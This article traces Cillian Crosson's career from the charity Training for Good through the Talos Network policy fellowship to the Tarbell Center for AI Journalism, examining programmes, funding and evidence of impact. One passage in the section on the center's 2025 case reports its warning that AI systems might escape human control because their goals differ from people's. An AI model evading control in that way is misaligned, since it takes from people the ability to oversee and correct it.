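# Cillian Crosson's career from Training for Good to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

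## Education, teaching and the founding of Training for Good

Cillian Crosson is the executive director of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence and funds reporting on it. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* quoted him under that title in December 2025, and he still held the post in October 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The center's one-year fellowship consists of three months of training followed by nine in a newsroom, according to its *Fellowship* page. The fellowship began at Training for Good, an earlier charity that Crosson founded in 2021 with Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson.

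Crosson studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin, where he won €35,000 in scholarships for academic excellence. He taught in a primary school for two years and spent one year as Training Officer of Niteline Dublin, a student helpline that he and his Training for Good co-founders called Ireland's largest student mental health organisation. He also led several introductory discussion courses on effective altruism, the movement that Training for Good came out of.

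These details all come from Training for Good's launch post of October 2021. The EA Forum's topic page, *Training for Good*, lists Crosson first among the post's three authors, so the founders were describing themselves, partly to persuade readers that they could run good courses. They gave no dates for his degree or his jobs. They credited him with five years' experience of delivering training. The school and the helpline account for three of those years, and the discussion courses may account for some of the rest. Most of the public record of his early career consists of biographies from organisations he ran. The profile he kept on the same forum while he was a director of Training for Good describes only that job.

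### The 2021 incubation programme

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its members donate to charities they judge unusually effective, or choose their careers by the same standard. Some take well-paid jobs so they can donate much of their salary, which they call earning to give. Newcomers often learn about these ideas in an introductory course of the kind Crosson led. The version run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, consisted of one-hour discussions over eight weeks.

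The three founders met through Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator that trains people to start charities, matches them with co-founders and helps them get seed funding. *Presenting* (Joey, 2021), the incubator's announcement of that year's results, reported more than 2,000 applications. Twenty-seven people from 16 countries finished the two months of intensive training. Some took jobs at existing organisations or went into research, and the rest started five charities. One set out to improve conditions for farmed shrimp in Southeast Asia, another to strengthen the bones of laying hens through better feed, and a third to reduce drinking through taxes on alcohol. The other two, High Impact Professionals and Training for Good, set out to serve the movement's own members.

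Training for Good received the largest grant of the round, $175,000 out of $537,000. Three other charities got $100,000 each, and the alcohol project got $62,000. Joey thanked three funders for the round as a whole: EA Funds, a group of professionals called the CE Seed Network, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation later renamed Coefficient Giving, which became the Tarbell Center's largest donor. Training for Good's founders, however, credited their $175,000 to the seed network alone. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for the incubator's 2021 round but, by the founders' account, was not the direct source of Crosson's first grant.

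Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* lists Crosson and van Putten as directors and Thompson as head of training. Van Putten had started several nonprofits and social enterprises in education, worked as a management consultant and directed EA Netherlands, the movement's Dutch branch. He is now co-founder and executive director at Moral Ambition. Thompson had co-founded the Entrepreneurs Academy in Ireland and spent more than ten years training and coaching staff at large companies. The founders cited this mix of experience as a reason to back them. Thompson's background supports the claim, but Thompson worked half-time. The two full-time founders had taught and led groups, and van Putten had helped launch a ten-month decision-making programme at the Dutch foreign ministry, but neither had comparable experience designing professional courses.

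### The founders' case for training

Training for Good started in response to complaints that too many people in the movement lacked useful work and that the movement had more money than its people could spend well.

On the first, the founders cited a survey of the movement that counted over 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted careers with a large social benefit. Many were struggling to find one. The founders thought this frustrated members and also hurt the movement, because people who found nothing concrete to do tended to drift away, and recruiting more members was worth little if the movement could not use those it already had. They wanted a way to put large numbers of people to work. Others in the movement had discussed the same wish under the name "Task Y", a placeholder for some useful job that almost any willing member could take up.

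The second complaint was about money. The founders cited an estimate by Ben Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that donors had committed about $46 billion to building up the movement and to causes concerned with the long-term future. Funding had grown faster than the number of people interested in these causes, which members called a "funding overhang". Spending on that scale would require projects that could each absorb around $100 million. Todd saw a shortage of researchers who could think of such projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them.

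Taken together, the complaints were that many people were willing to help but few had the scarce skills. Training is an obvious remedy for such a mismatch if a course can teach those skills. A day of practice may well improve someone's salary negotiation, but it is much more doubtful that a course of a few weeks can prepare a graduate to run a $100 million project. The founders' argument relied on shortages of this second, more demanding kind of skill.

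The founders had modest evidence that courses worked, and said so. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, had followed participants over time in studies of a nine-week online course and of individual advice calls. The results weakly suggested that a call helped each participant slightly more, while the course did slightly more good per dollar. Charity Entrepreneurship's own programme had helped to launch 16 organisations. The founders also cited the popularity of other courses, which is evidence of demand more than of effect. There was reason to expect demand, since 80% of the movement's members were under 35 and more than half put building skills and credentials ahead of doing good directly in their next job.

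The founders also valued training because it did not tie them to a single cause. The same organisation could train people working on animal welfare one year and on something else the next, or teach a skill that several causes needed. The founders said they were deeply uncertain about which moral outlook was right and expected diminishing returns from backing any one of them, so they planned to divide their effort among several. In their published plan, they left room to change subject but did not mention journalism or artificial intelligence.

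Readers of the two announcements found some of the weak points. One commenter on the launch post warned against confusing careers that do good with jobs at the movement's own organisations, which did not have room for many more staff. This is a serious problem for the first half of the argument, because if the number of jobs is what holds people back, better-trained applicants will mostly displace one another. The commenter preferred to equip people for work outside the movement's few main organisations, and the founders did plan to train future civil servants.

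Another reader asked why grantmaking skill was thought to be in short supply, and got no answer in the thread. In a comment on the incubator's announcement, Michael Plant asked why there was no management course for people already working at the movement's organisations. Van Putten replied that the team was considering one for its second year. Its omission from the first year was odd, since the founders had listed managers among the people in short supply.

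The longest exchange was about age. The founders wanted to hold a retreat for executives with at least ten years' experience. A commenter doubted that people over 30 would change career and suggested focusing on gifted school pupils instead. Van Putten replied that EA Netherlands had run workshops for people aged about 35 on average, and that three of the 25 participants later made large changes, such as pledging substantial sums or moving to a different kind of job. There was no control group, as he acknowledged, and the participants had signed up because they already wanted to do more good. In another reply, the team conceded that it had little data, but argued that the retreat was worth trying because the movement had neglected older professionals and would therefore learn more from a trial.

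### How they chose the first four programmes

The founders believed that organisations do best with a narrow focus, but they did not yet know which focus to choose. They called their first year an "exploration year", in which they would value what they learned from a programme more than its immediate results.

They began with a list of more than 40 possible programmes, drawn from Charity Entrepreneurship's suggestions, posts on the EA Forum and their own brainstorming. To sort it they used a weighted factor model. In a model of this type the assessor rates each idea on several criteria, multiplies each rating by the weight of its criterion and adds up the products, so that every idea ends with a single score. Training for Good published the seven criteria and their weights:

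| Criterion | Weight | What the founders asked |
|---|---|---|
| Trainability | 27% | How likely are we to succeed in teaching this? |
| Ease of monitoring and evaluation | 17% | Are the results that matter clear and measurable? |
| Personal fit | 15% | Does our experience suit us to run it? |
| Time of feedback loop | 14% | How soon will we know whether it worked? |
| Theory of change | 12% | How much do we believe the reasoning from course to benefit? |
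| Ease of recruitment | 12% | Can we attract enough suitable applicants? |
| Neglectedness | 8% | How well do others already teach this? |

The weights add up to 105%. Dividing them all by 1.05 would not change the ranking, but an error in just one weight could have changed the order of items with close scores.

The founders gave measurability and speed of feedback a combined 31 points, more than trainability and nearly four times as much as neglectedness. None of the seven questions covered how much good a programme would do if it succeeded. The founders estimated that only at the next step, when they made rough calculations of expected impact for the ten best-scoring ideas, so a programme with a large but slow benefit could have been dropped before anyone estimated its size. This order of work was defensible for a team with one seed grant and a year to prove itself, because it needed pilots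 that gave results quickly. But it favoured short courses over the long fellowships for which the charity later became known. By 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship reported, the team was judging itself by the career changes it had brought about, adjusted for their value and for what would have happened anyway, a measure that usually took a year or more to give results. The fellowships would therefore probably have scored badly on measurability and speed of feedback in 2021.

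The process produced four pilots, which the founders grouped under three approaches. The first approach, with two pilots, was for members of the movement whose abilities were going to waste. "Effective Careers in the Civil Service", planned for January 2022, would help students and recent graduates compare government careers and prepare for interviews. The founders were still surveying current and aspiring policymakers to find out which skills, if any, they lacked and could learn. "Grantmaking for Impact", planned for around July, would prepare people to give away money, whether at the movement's own funds or at foundations outside it. The second approach was to bring in experienced people from outside the movement, and its pilot was the week-long retreat for executives, planned for around May.

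The last approach was to help people already in valuable positions to do more. It led to the first pilot, a one-day course in salary negotiation for people earning to give, with up to four coaching sessions afterwards. The idea was that participants would negotiate a raise and donate more. Trial sessions began online in October 2021, with a London session in November and another online in December. This was the only pilot for which the founders gave a forecast in the text of their post, $20,000 to $22,000 in donations that would not otherwise have been made, or about an eighth of the seed grant. They picked the programme largely for what they could learn from it, which is consistent with the small forecast.

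They described the list as provisional and estimated a chance of about 65% that they would decide not to run at least one of the four. By September 2022, they expected to see at least one of three signs of success compared with similar control groups: trainees entering high-impact careers or showing promise of doing so, trainees significantly improving their career plans, or people in valuable roles increasing their impact. If they saw none of these, they would consider replacing training with something else or closing.

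Training for Good published a date by which it might shut down, which few new charities do. Its test was fairly lenient, because any one sign of promise was enough and reaching a final-stage interview counted as one, but the timetable was tighter. The grantmaking course was planned for July, so its graduates would have had about two months to show any change, and the executives perhaps four. Only the negotiation course and the civil service programme had time to produce clear results before the deadline. Charity Entrepreneurship recorded that the team discontinued all its first-year programmes in favour of others it thought more promising.

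## What Training for Good tried, dropped and kept

In November 2022, Training for Good reported that it had tried about seven programmes in its first year and discontinued six. It kept the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European technology policy, and was about to add the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists. Three of the four pilots planned in 2021 had run in some form. The fourth, a retreat for executives, is not on the list and apparently never ran. The founders had expected that they would probably skip at least one pilot.

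### The salary negotiation course

The salary negotiation course is the best documented of the six. About 25 people attended the first version in late 2021. Training for Good's *Apply to Negotiating for Good* described the second, in February 2022, as a free three-hour workshop with a 90-minute practice session two weeks later. Participants used worksheets to build a case for a raise, planned the conversation from the first message to each counter-offer, and rehearsed it in five-minute role plays. In return, Training for Good asked them to pledge at least half of any raise to effective charities.

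The founders had forecast $20,000 to $22,000 in extra donations. If participants gave half of their raises for one year, they would need $40,000 to $44,000 in raises to meet that forecast, or about $1,200 for each of the 35 people who took part in February. The target was modest, and the charity had said that quite a few of the first group had already negotiated sizeable increases. But it gave no figure for raises or donations in its November report, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast came true.

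Training for Good instead reported a recommendation score of 9.1 out of 10, and said participants' self-rated confidence in their negotiating skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5. It called the first number a net promoter score. That measure is normally the percentage of people who would recommend something minus the percentage who would advise against it, so 9.1 was presumably the average answer on a ten-point scale.

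Despite these scores, the founders were unsure whether the course did more good than harm. They worried that a raise might persuade some people to stay in jobs where they could donate relatively little, even though they were well suited to working directly on an important problem. It might also discourage others from switching to work that would let them earn and donate far more, such as quantitative trading or starting a company. Someone could give the course ten out of ten after winning a $6,000 raise and donating $3,000 a year, even if the raise led them to turn down a job that would have let them donate $30,000.

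A satisfaction score mostly measures whether people found a session useful. The founders needed to know what participants would have done without it, and how long the difference would last. When asked for a testimonial, one participant in the first version replied that it would be easier to write after finding out how the negotiation went. A control group would have helped, since people who sign up for such a course may be about to ask for a raise anyway. The founders had planned to use control groups but reported no such comparison.

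### The other five

The grantmaking course lasted six weeks and had about ten participants. Training for Good judged it largely unsuccessful, probably because most participants had no money to give away and could not see how to apply what they learned. Conversations with grantmakers had also produced mixed evidence that anyone needed the course, although the founders had named grantmakers as a shortage a year earlier. Another reason was a new programme from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which let more people hand out grants. That reason no longer held when the report appeared, because FTX had filed for bankruptcy four days earlier.

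The Red Team Challenge taught people to "red team" an idea, or search hard for its faults. Thirty-five people in ten teams examined ideas influential within effective altruism, and some posted their critiques on the EA Forum. The charity did not report whether anyone changed their mind as a result.

The planned civil service course became Impactful Policy Careers, which ran for two days in December 2021 and for four weeks in March 2022. It had arguably the best results of the six. Several participants moved to policy jobs that the charity considered more valuable, and they gave the course a substantial share of the credit. The charity passed the course on to former trainees and interns. It also ended a three-day bootcamp for about ten would-be founders and a subsidised coaching scheme for 20 people, many of them leaders in the movement.

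The charity's main goal for its first year was to produce knowledge, but it did not expect to write up detailed lessons from the programmes it had dropped. It offered to talk to anyone who wanted to take one over. This was understandable for a small team, but others in the movement learned much less from the experiments than they might have.

### The move to fellowships

From then on, Training for Good would only run fellowships that placed people directly in the first stage of a valuable but hard-to-enter career. The founders wanted to concentrate on fewer things and thought the policy fellowship had been worth far more than anything else they had tried. They also gave three arguments for this type of programme.

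One was speed. They expected to know within about six months whether a fellowship was working, because they could see whether fellows received job offers. But by August 2023, Training for Good was telling job applicants that successful career changes could take 18 months or more to appear, and that it was too soon for strong conclusions.

The founders also wanted fewer steps between the training and the career. Someone who finishes a planning workshop still has to choose a path, apply and be hired, and may give up at any of these points, whereas a fellow starts work at a relevant organisation straight away. This is probably the best of the arguments, though a placement that the programme pays for is not the same as a job. The host risks little by accepting a fellow, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of demand than an offer of a salary.

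The last argument was about the founders' own abilities. They thought a good fellowship depended on finding openings, arranging placements and mentors, and selecting candidates, not on expertise in the career itself. They considered themselves unusually good at building partnerships. Fellows would also learn much of the work from their hosts, so the charity would depend less on its own courses.

The founders made this decision while the first policy fellows were still in their placements. They knew they could recruit people and find hosts for them, but they did not yet know how many would stay in the field. They had also planned a third programme, without announcing what it was. In August 2023 the charity still listed only two, and both now focused on risks from advanced AI.

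### The EU Tech Policy Fellowship

Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* described the fellowship's first edition in March 2022. The programme was open only to EU citizens and began with a part-time study group, with about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion each week. Fellows then spent a week in Brussels for workshops, lectures and networking before taking one of two tracks. One track placed them for three or four months at a host organisation, such as the think tanks The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The other gave them a month of help with applications to the European Commission, political parties and similar employers. Most stipends were €1,250 to €1,750 a month.

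The draft syllabus, Training for Good's *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, came to about 60 hours, 60% of them on AI governance and policy. Topics included discriminatory algorithms, military uses of AI, the market for computer chips, and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The founders argued that many good candidates never applied for policy jobs because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice at applying, and that help at the start of a career could change its course.

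Twelve fellows took part in 2022. Training for Good reported seven think tank placements in its summary but six in its breakdown of the cohort, with four other fellows getting help with applications and two pursuing other goals. The breakdown adds up to 12, so six looks more likely, unless a seventh fellow had already finished or left. The fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 4.9 out of 5, a rating with the same limits as the negotiation course's 9.1.

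For the second edition, Training for Good added another week in Brussels, in which fellows would develop a policy proposal, and lengthened the placements to about five months. It also became more specific about what fellows might do afterwards, such as working on technical standards under the AI Act, the European Union's law regulating AI, or on the law's enforcement and later revision. By August 2023, the charity counted 13 think-tank placements in all, though some had probably not started, because the second edition's were due to begin in September. One former fellow had co-founded an AI think tank that worked with the United Nations, and others were advising members of the European Parliament.

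Most of the money came from funds within the effective altruism movement. Longterm Wiki's *EU Tech Policy Fellowship with ~10 trainees* records $69,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in July 2022 for the fellowship's first edition. Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* records $114,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which the charity thanked for supporting the second edition. The largest grant of the period was $593,000 in October 2022, probably also from the EA Infrastructure Fund. It covered a year's pay for 4.5 full-time-equivalent staff, plus stipends for trainees entering AI governance, journalism and other fields.

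With the $175,000 seed grant, these sums come to $951,000. That fits the charity's statement in August 2023 that it had raised about $1 million, but not the $1.54 million that Charity Entrepreneurship gave as the charity's total for January 2023.

### Talos Network and Crosson's part in it

On the EA Forum, Jan-Willem van Putten announced the first two editions of the policy fellowship. Crosson, who posts there as Cillian_, announced the negotiation course, the coaching, the Red Team Challenge and the journalism fellowship.

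In December 2023 Crosson advertised for someone to move the policy work out of Training for Good. The advert, *Hiring a CEO & EU Tech Policy Lead to launch an AI policy career org in Europe*, proposed a separate organisation called Talos Institute, with the fellowship as its main programme. The new executive director would found the organisation, have full responsibility for its success and earn €70,000 to €90,000. About 30 people had been through the fellowship by then. The charity planned to run it twice a year and expected more than 30 fellows in 2024 alone. Open Philanthropy was the main funder, and the money would last until about December 2024.

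The organisation took the name Talos Network, but Crosson was still running it almost a year later. In a November 2024 appeal for donations, Talos Network (2024) called him "our founder and executive director" and announced that he was leaving to concentrate on Tarbell. Conrad, the organisation's talent lead, wrote a version of the appeal for the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, which listed Crosson as interim executive director. Either the 2023 search failed or whoever took the job left within months. Conrad also wrote that Training for Good had split into Talos and Tarbell, each with a budget above $1.5 million in 2024. Crosson was therefore leading both organisations at once.

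"Co-founder" seems a fairer title for Crosson than "founder", since van Putten helped start the fellowship. Happenstance's online profile *David Conrad* describes Conrad as managing director and current leader of Talos, but this is weak evidence for who took over from Crosson.

It was a bad time for Talos to change leaders. It still needed to raise most of its $2.9 million budget for 2025 and had money only until January. Without significant funding within two months, it would have to consider pausing its work. It asked donors for $18,000 to fund one more placement, which was the cost of adding a fellow to its existing programme. The whole budget came to more than $70,000 for each of the 35 to 40 new fellows planned for the year, but it also covered a new fellowship stream and the search for a chief executive.

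The Manifund page raised nothing, but Talos survived. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $461,069, which Longterm Wiki dates to January 2025, for two cohorts of the fellowship and general costs. That October, the Centre for Future Generations, a host in Brussels, announced three new fellows in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. By then Talos was worried about depending on one American donor, because some European institutions hesitate to accept staff funded that way. It has found at least one other source of money, a $129,000 grant listed in Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026). It is also piloting an incubator for new AI policy organisations, much as Charity Entrepreneurship once incubated Training for Good.

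### The external review

In November 2022 the founders promised an external review of Training for Good in the second half of 2023, partly to guard against their own motivated reasoning, and said they would publish it by default. The following year, Charity Entrepreneurship described a narrower commitment, with a review of the policy fellowship in October 2023 and a follow-up on the journalism fellowship in March 2024. Donors would see the full review by default, and the public would see as much of it as possible.

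Crosson's advertisement of December 2023 said that an external evaluation was under way, with results expected in early 2024. It said the charity had already decided to double the size of the programme because early indications were very good.

The review does not seem to have been published, and its findings are unknown. The best evidence is Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 AI safety training programmes, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, which found that Talos had published neither a retrospective nor an impact report. Talos did not cite the review in its 2024 appeal or in a later one, though a favourable result would have helped. Donors may have seen it privately. A commenter from MATS, another programme in the audit, wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without sharing the results, and had probably done the same with its other large grantees.

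There is no review, but Talos Network's fundraising appeal, *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, reported in late 2025 that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety. Talos also claimed an alumni network of more than 100 and did not explain who was missing from the 83. It cited an 80,000 Hours survey in which organisations working on AI safety ranked Talos the second-best source of policy talent. Employers can compare Talos fellows with other applicants, so their opinions are useful, but the ranking does not measure how many fellows would have found similar work anyway.

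Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to a field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the post. A commenter on the Talos appeal asked whether fellows did more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would have hired instead. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants, which would help show whether participants would have entered the field anyway.

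Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, using application scores that the programmes already hold. Talos had only 32 applications in 2022, too few for much of a test, but nearly 1,000 for its spring 2025 cohort. Even then, one cohort has few fellows, and Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool data from several programmes.

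## How the Tarbell Fellowship became a center for AI journalism

The Tarbell Fellowship began with a broader focus than artificial intelligence. In November 2022, Training for Good described it as a one-year programme for early-career journalists who wanted to cover subjects affecting billions of people, such as global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). More than 950 people applied for up to ten places in the first cohort, compared with 32 applications for the policy fellowship that year.

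Fellows would get $35,000 to $50,000, depending on their location and circumstances. An experienced journalist would mentor each fellow, calling once a fortnight, setting goals and critiquing their work. The mentors had experience at the New York Times, the Economist, the BBC and Vox's Future Perfect section. The cohort would spend two weeks together in and around Oxford in March 2023, then meet online every week for talks, training and assignments.

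The plan did not mention a newsroom placement, which was odd given Training for Good's new commitment to placing people directly in careers. Without one, a fellow with a stipend and a mentor would still have to persuade editors to publish their stories.

### The turn to AI and to newsrooms

Both changes came within about two years. The fellowship had turned to AI by August 2023, and placements were central to it by 2024, when fellows spent nine months at outlets such as MIT Technology Review, The Information and Time, according to Tarbell's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*. The narrower focus probably made hosts easier to find, since an editor is more likely to need an AI reporter than someone whose interests range from animal welfare to existential risk.

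The fellowship had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The Tarbell Center planned to take 20 in 2026, five of them senior. It is not clear how many started that June. The center's list of partner newsrooms now includes NPR, CBS News, CNBC, USA Today, Fortune and Science.

Pay rose as well:

| Edition | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35,000–$50,000 | none |
| 2024 | up to $50,000 | none |
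| 2025 | up to $70,000 | none |
| 2026–27 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027–28 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) asked senior fellows for at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. The minimum for 2027–28 is seven. The fellowship began as a programme for beginners but now competes for people who already have careers. Its stated purpose in 2022 was to help talented and altruistic people enter a difficult profession. In the latest call for applicants, which Chris Roush's news site for business journalists carried as *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (2026), the goal is to provide newsrooms with the capacity to cover AI.

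### From a project to a charity

Tarbell at first had no charity of its own, so it took donations through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on behalf of a project without charitable status. Donors formally gave to the sponsor, a Maryland charitable trust called the Players Philanthropy Fund, which used the name of Crosson's older organisation and appeared as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as"). Tarbell was still using this arrangement when it advertised its 2024 placements.

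Tarbell later became a separate organization, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. Its page on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which includes its 2025 appeal, describes the center as an independent public charity. The center does not accept anonymous donations above $10,000.

The center simplified this history on its 2025 fundraising page, writing that Crosson "founded Tarbell in 2022" after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, having previously co-founded Talos Network and Training for Good. The year is right for the fellowship but not for the center, because in 2022 Tarbell was only one programme within Training for Good, and its first fellows were not due to start until March 2023. "Previously" is also slightly misleading, since Crosson was still running Talos in late 2024. "Founder" is a reasonable title because Crosson stayed with the fellowship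 from its announcement onwards, but the fellowship began inside an organisation with three founders.

### The 2025 case for AI journalism

The center makes a detailed case for funding news about AI on its fundraising page, which lists Crosson first among the staff. It wrote in 2025 that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might pose society-wide risks, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, mass unemployment, or systems that escape human control because their goals differ from ours. It gave four reasons journalism would matter during this period.

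Some of the largest AI companies have published safety policies describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Where no law enforces these promises, reporters can check whether the companies keep them. Reporters can also show how the industry tries to influence regulation. The center's examples were the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the industry. The center's third reason was "warning shots", early incidents that suggest worse ones may follow. A reporter who understands the technology could recognise them and report them with suitable urgency. Finally, policymakers and company employees need accurate information to make decisions about risk.

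The first two reasons are the most convincing, because they don't depend on the forecast. Readers benefit from knowing whether a company broke a promise even if advanced AI is 50 years away. The argument about warning shots is harder to judge, because experts often disagree about whether an incident is an early sign of catastrophe or an ordinary software failure.

The center then explained why newsrooms would not do this work without help. Most lack reliable income, so they neglect long investigations, and editors with few staff focus on the day's news. Even a good technology desk tends to put product releases and funding deals ahead of slower developments, such as research findings or Chinese policy. In the earlier appeal, Tarbell had estimated that only a few dozen journalists covered AI full time.

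These are familiar problems of the news business, and they would justify subsidies for many subjects. The center also gave an explanation specific to AI, which was that journalists doubted transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society, largely because few had studied the evidence closely. That may be true of many reporters, but the appeal did not discuss the possibility that someone could study the evidence and remain sceptical. The center wanted news organisations to treat AI with at least the urgency they give climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that deeply understood AI's large-scale risks. This goes further than asking for more reporting, since it includes a view of how serious the subject is.

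The center described the risks of AI more broadly on Every.org than on Manifund. It mentioned faked nude images, biased algorithms and scams before pandemics and human extinction. It also acknowledged that AI could speed up medicine and economic growth, and that the companies' talk of human-level AI might be "marketing hype". Both pages belonged to the same campaign and offered the same matching money. The center probably wrote them for different readers, as many of Manifund's users already worry about AI risk.

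Tarbell first hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029, but its target in the 2025 appeal was 10,000 by 2030. If 20 fellows each published one story a week for nine months, they would produce about 780 a year, so to reach that target the center would need many more fellows or a large contribution from its other programmes. The target also counts a quick news item and a six-month investigation equally, although the case for funding depended mainly on the shortage of investigations.

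### Fellowships, grants, residencies and *Transformer*

The fellowship is still the main programme. Applicants for 2027–28 take a work test and then interview with Tarbell. The remaining candidates interview with newsrooms, which gives the hosts some say over whom they get. Training is online and full time from June to August, followed by a week in person. Placements start in September in London, Hong Kong and five US cities. The Tarbell Center rarely sponsors visas, which rules out many applicants from other countries. Some fellows can extend their placement by a year.

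The center's reporting grants fund individual projects. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) describes awards of $1,000 to $20,000, open to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world. The money can pay for a reporter's time, travel or other costs. By September 2025, the center had funded more than 25 projects, including an investigation of the defence company Anduril's plans in Britain and a series on AI's energy use in MIT Technology Review.

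Residencies give established writers time to work on AI. The first three went to Nathaniel Popper, formerly of the New York Times; Shakeel Hashim, formerly of the Economist; and Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at Rest of World. Popper spent six months studying AI and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. The center hoped to support eight residents a year by 2027.

Hashim's residency turned into *Transformer*, a publication about AI that the center runs itself. It is meant to help decision-makers anticipate and steer the technology's effects. It had over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and the center wanted more than 40,000, with a staff of five. Unlike the center's other programmes, *Transformer* has an editor employed by the center. The center also owns the publication, and both have the same main funder. When a fellow writes for the Guardian, by contrast, the Guardian's editors decide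 what appears.

### The $10 million fund for newsrooms

The 2025 appeal also proposed a pilot that would give $500,000 directly to news organisations in 2026. The programme that opened that October was 20 times as large, and the center intends to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, as Roush reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026). Existing outlets can apply for money to set up reporting teams, investigative units or new sections, and founders can apply for money to start new ventures and series. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

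The first two awards went to NPR projects and together exceeded the amount planned for the entire pilot. *Machine Gods*, a free, twice-weekly video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, made in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000 to expand its coverage of AI, politics and money. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that most later grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, with a few perhaps reaching several million. The center has about $9.3 million left to award, which means at least 19 more grants if none exceeds $500,000.

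The fund's priorities closely follow the 2025 argument and include the conduct of leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, China, and the labour market. Recipients make all editorial decisions, but the center decides which subjects and teams to support.

The fund also changes the center's role. Crosson told Semafor that newsrooms need resources for strong coverage and that the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. A fellow is one junior or mid-career reporter among many, and a $15,000 grant may pay for one article. A $500,000 grant can pay for a whole team, which may have to close if the grant ends.

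Abu-Fadel put the center's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. This probably refers to reporting grants and can hardly include fellows' stipends, which could cost more than $1 million in one year for 16 people at up to $70,000 each. But the center had planned to give $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025 and $800,000 in 2026, so either it gave far less than planned or the $400,000 figure is incomplete.

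### Who paid for it

The grants database Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $25,993,457 in income since 2022:

| Funder | Number of grants | Total given | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2.11 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $0.59 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $0.15 million | 1% |
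| Seven small donors | 7 | $0.04 million | 0.2% |

The total is a reasonable guide to scale but needs some corrections. The EA Infrastructure Fund's money matches Training for Good's large grant of October 2022, so only part of it supported journalism. The small donations include $28,650 the center has since returned. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists seven funders missing from the database, including ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts.

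Tarbell's funding by year is clear only in outline. After the 2022 grant, the Future of Life Institute gave money in 2024. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported Tarbell in 2024 and 2025. These grants came to $1.3 million, and Tallinn gave another $807,000 in September 2026.

Coefficient Giving's contribution is harder to date. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $575,000 to Training for Good for the Tarbell Fellowship, general running costs and an extension for one fellow. Longterm Wiki reproduces a later version of the notice, with the sum increased to $999,000 in February 2025. If the database uses the higher figure, the foundation's other four grants total about $22.1 million. Most of this probably arrived in 2025 or 2026, because Tarbell's budget was only a little above $1.5 million in 2024, and in September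 2025 it still needed another $6.4 million for the following year.

Small donations hardly changed the center's mix of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $200,000 in public donations, but the Every.org campaign raised $42,428 of its $400,000 goal. *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses that the publication has the same main backer as the center.

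### Results and doubts

By September 2025, the center had supported more than 50 journalists through its fellowship, grants and residencies. It measured its success mainly by how many full-time fellowship alumni moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, and 42% had done so. The others were freelancing, had gone into useful work outside journalism, or had stayed at their host newsroom for another year at Tarbell's expense.

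The percentage is based on very few people. The first cohort had at most ten places, the second had seven fellows, and the third had probably not finished. With 17 alumni or fewer, the only fraction that rounds to 42% is five out of 12, so one more hire would have raised the figure to 50%.

There was also no comparison group. A programme that chooses ten people from 950 should get some who would have found good jobs anyway. Laura Thomas-Walters proposed comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, and the center could use its work tests and interviews to do this. Job offers from host newsrooms would also be useful evidence.

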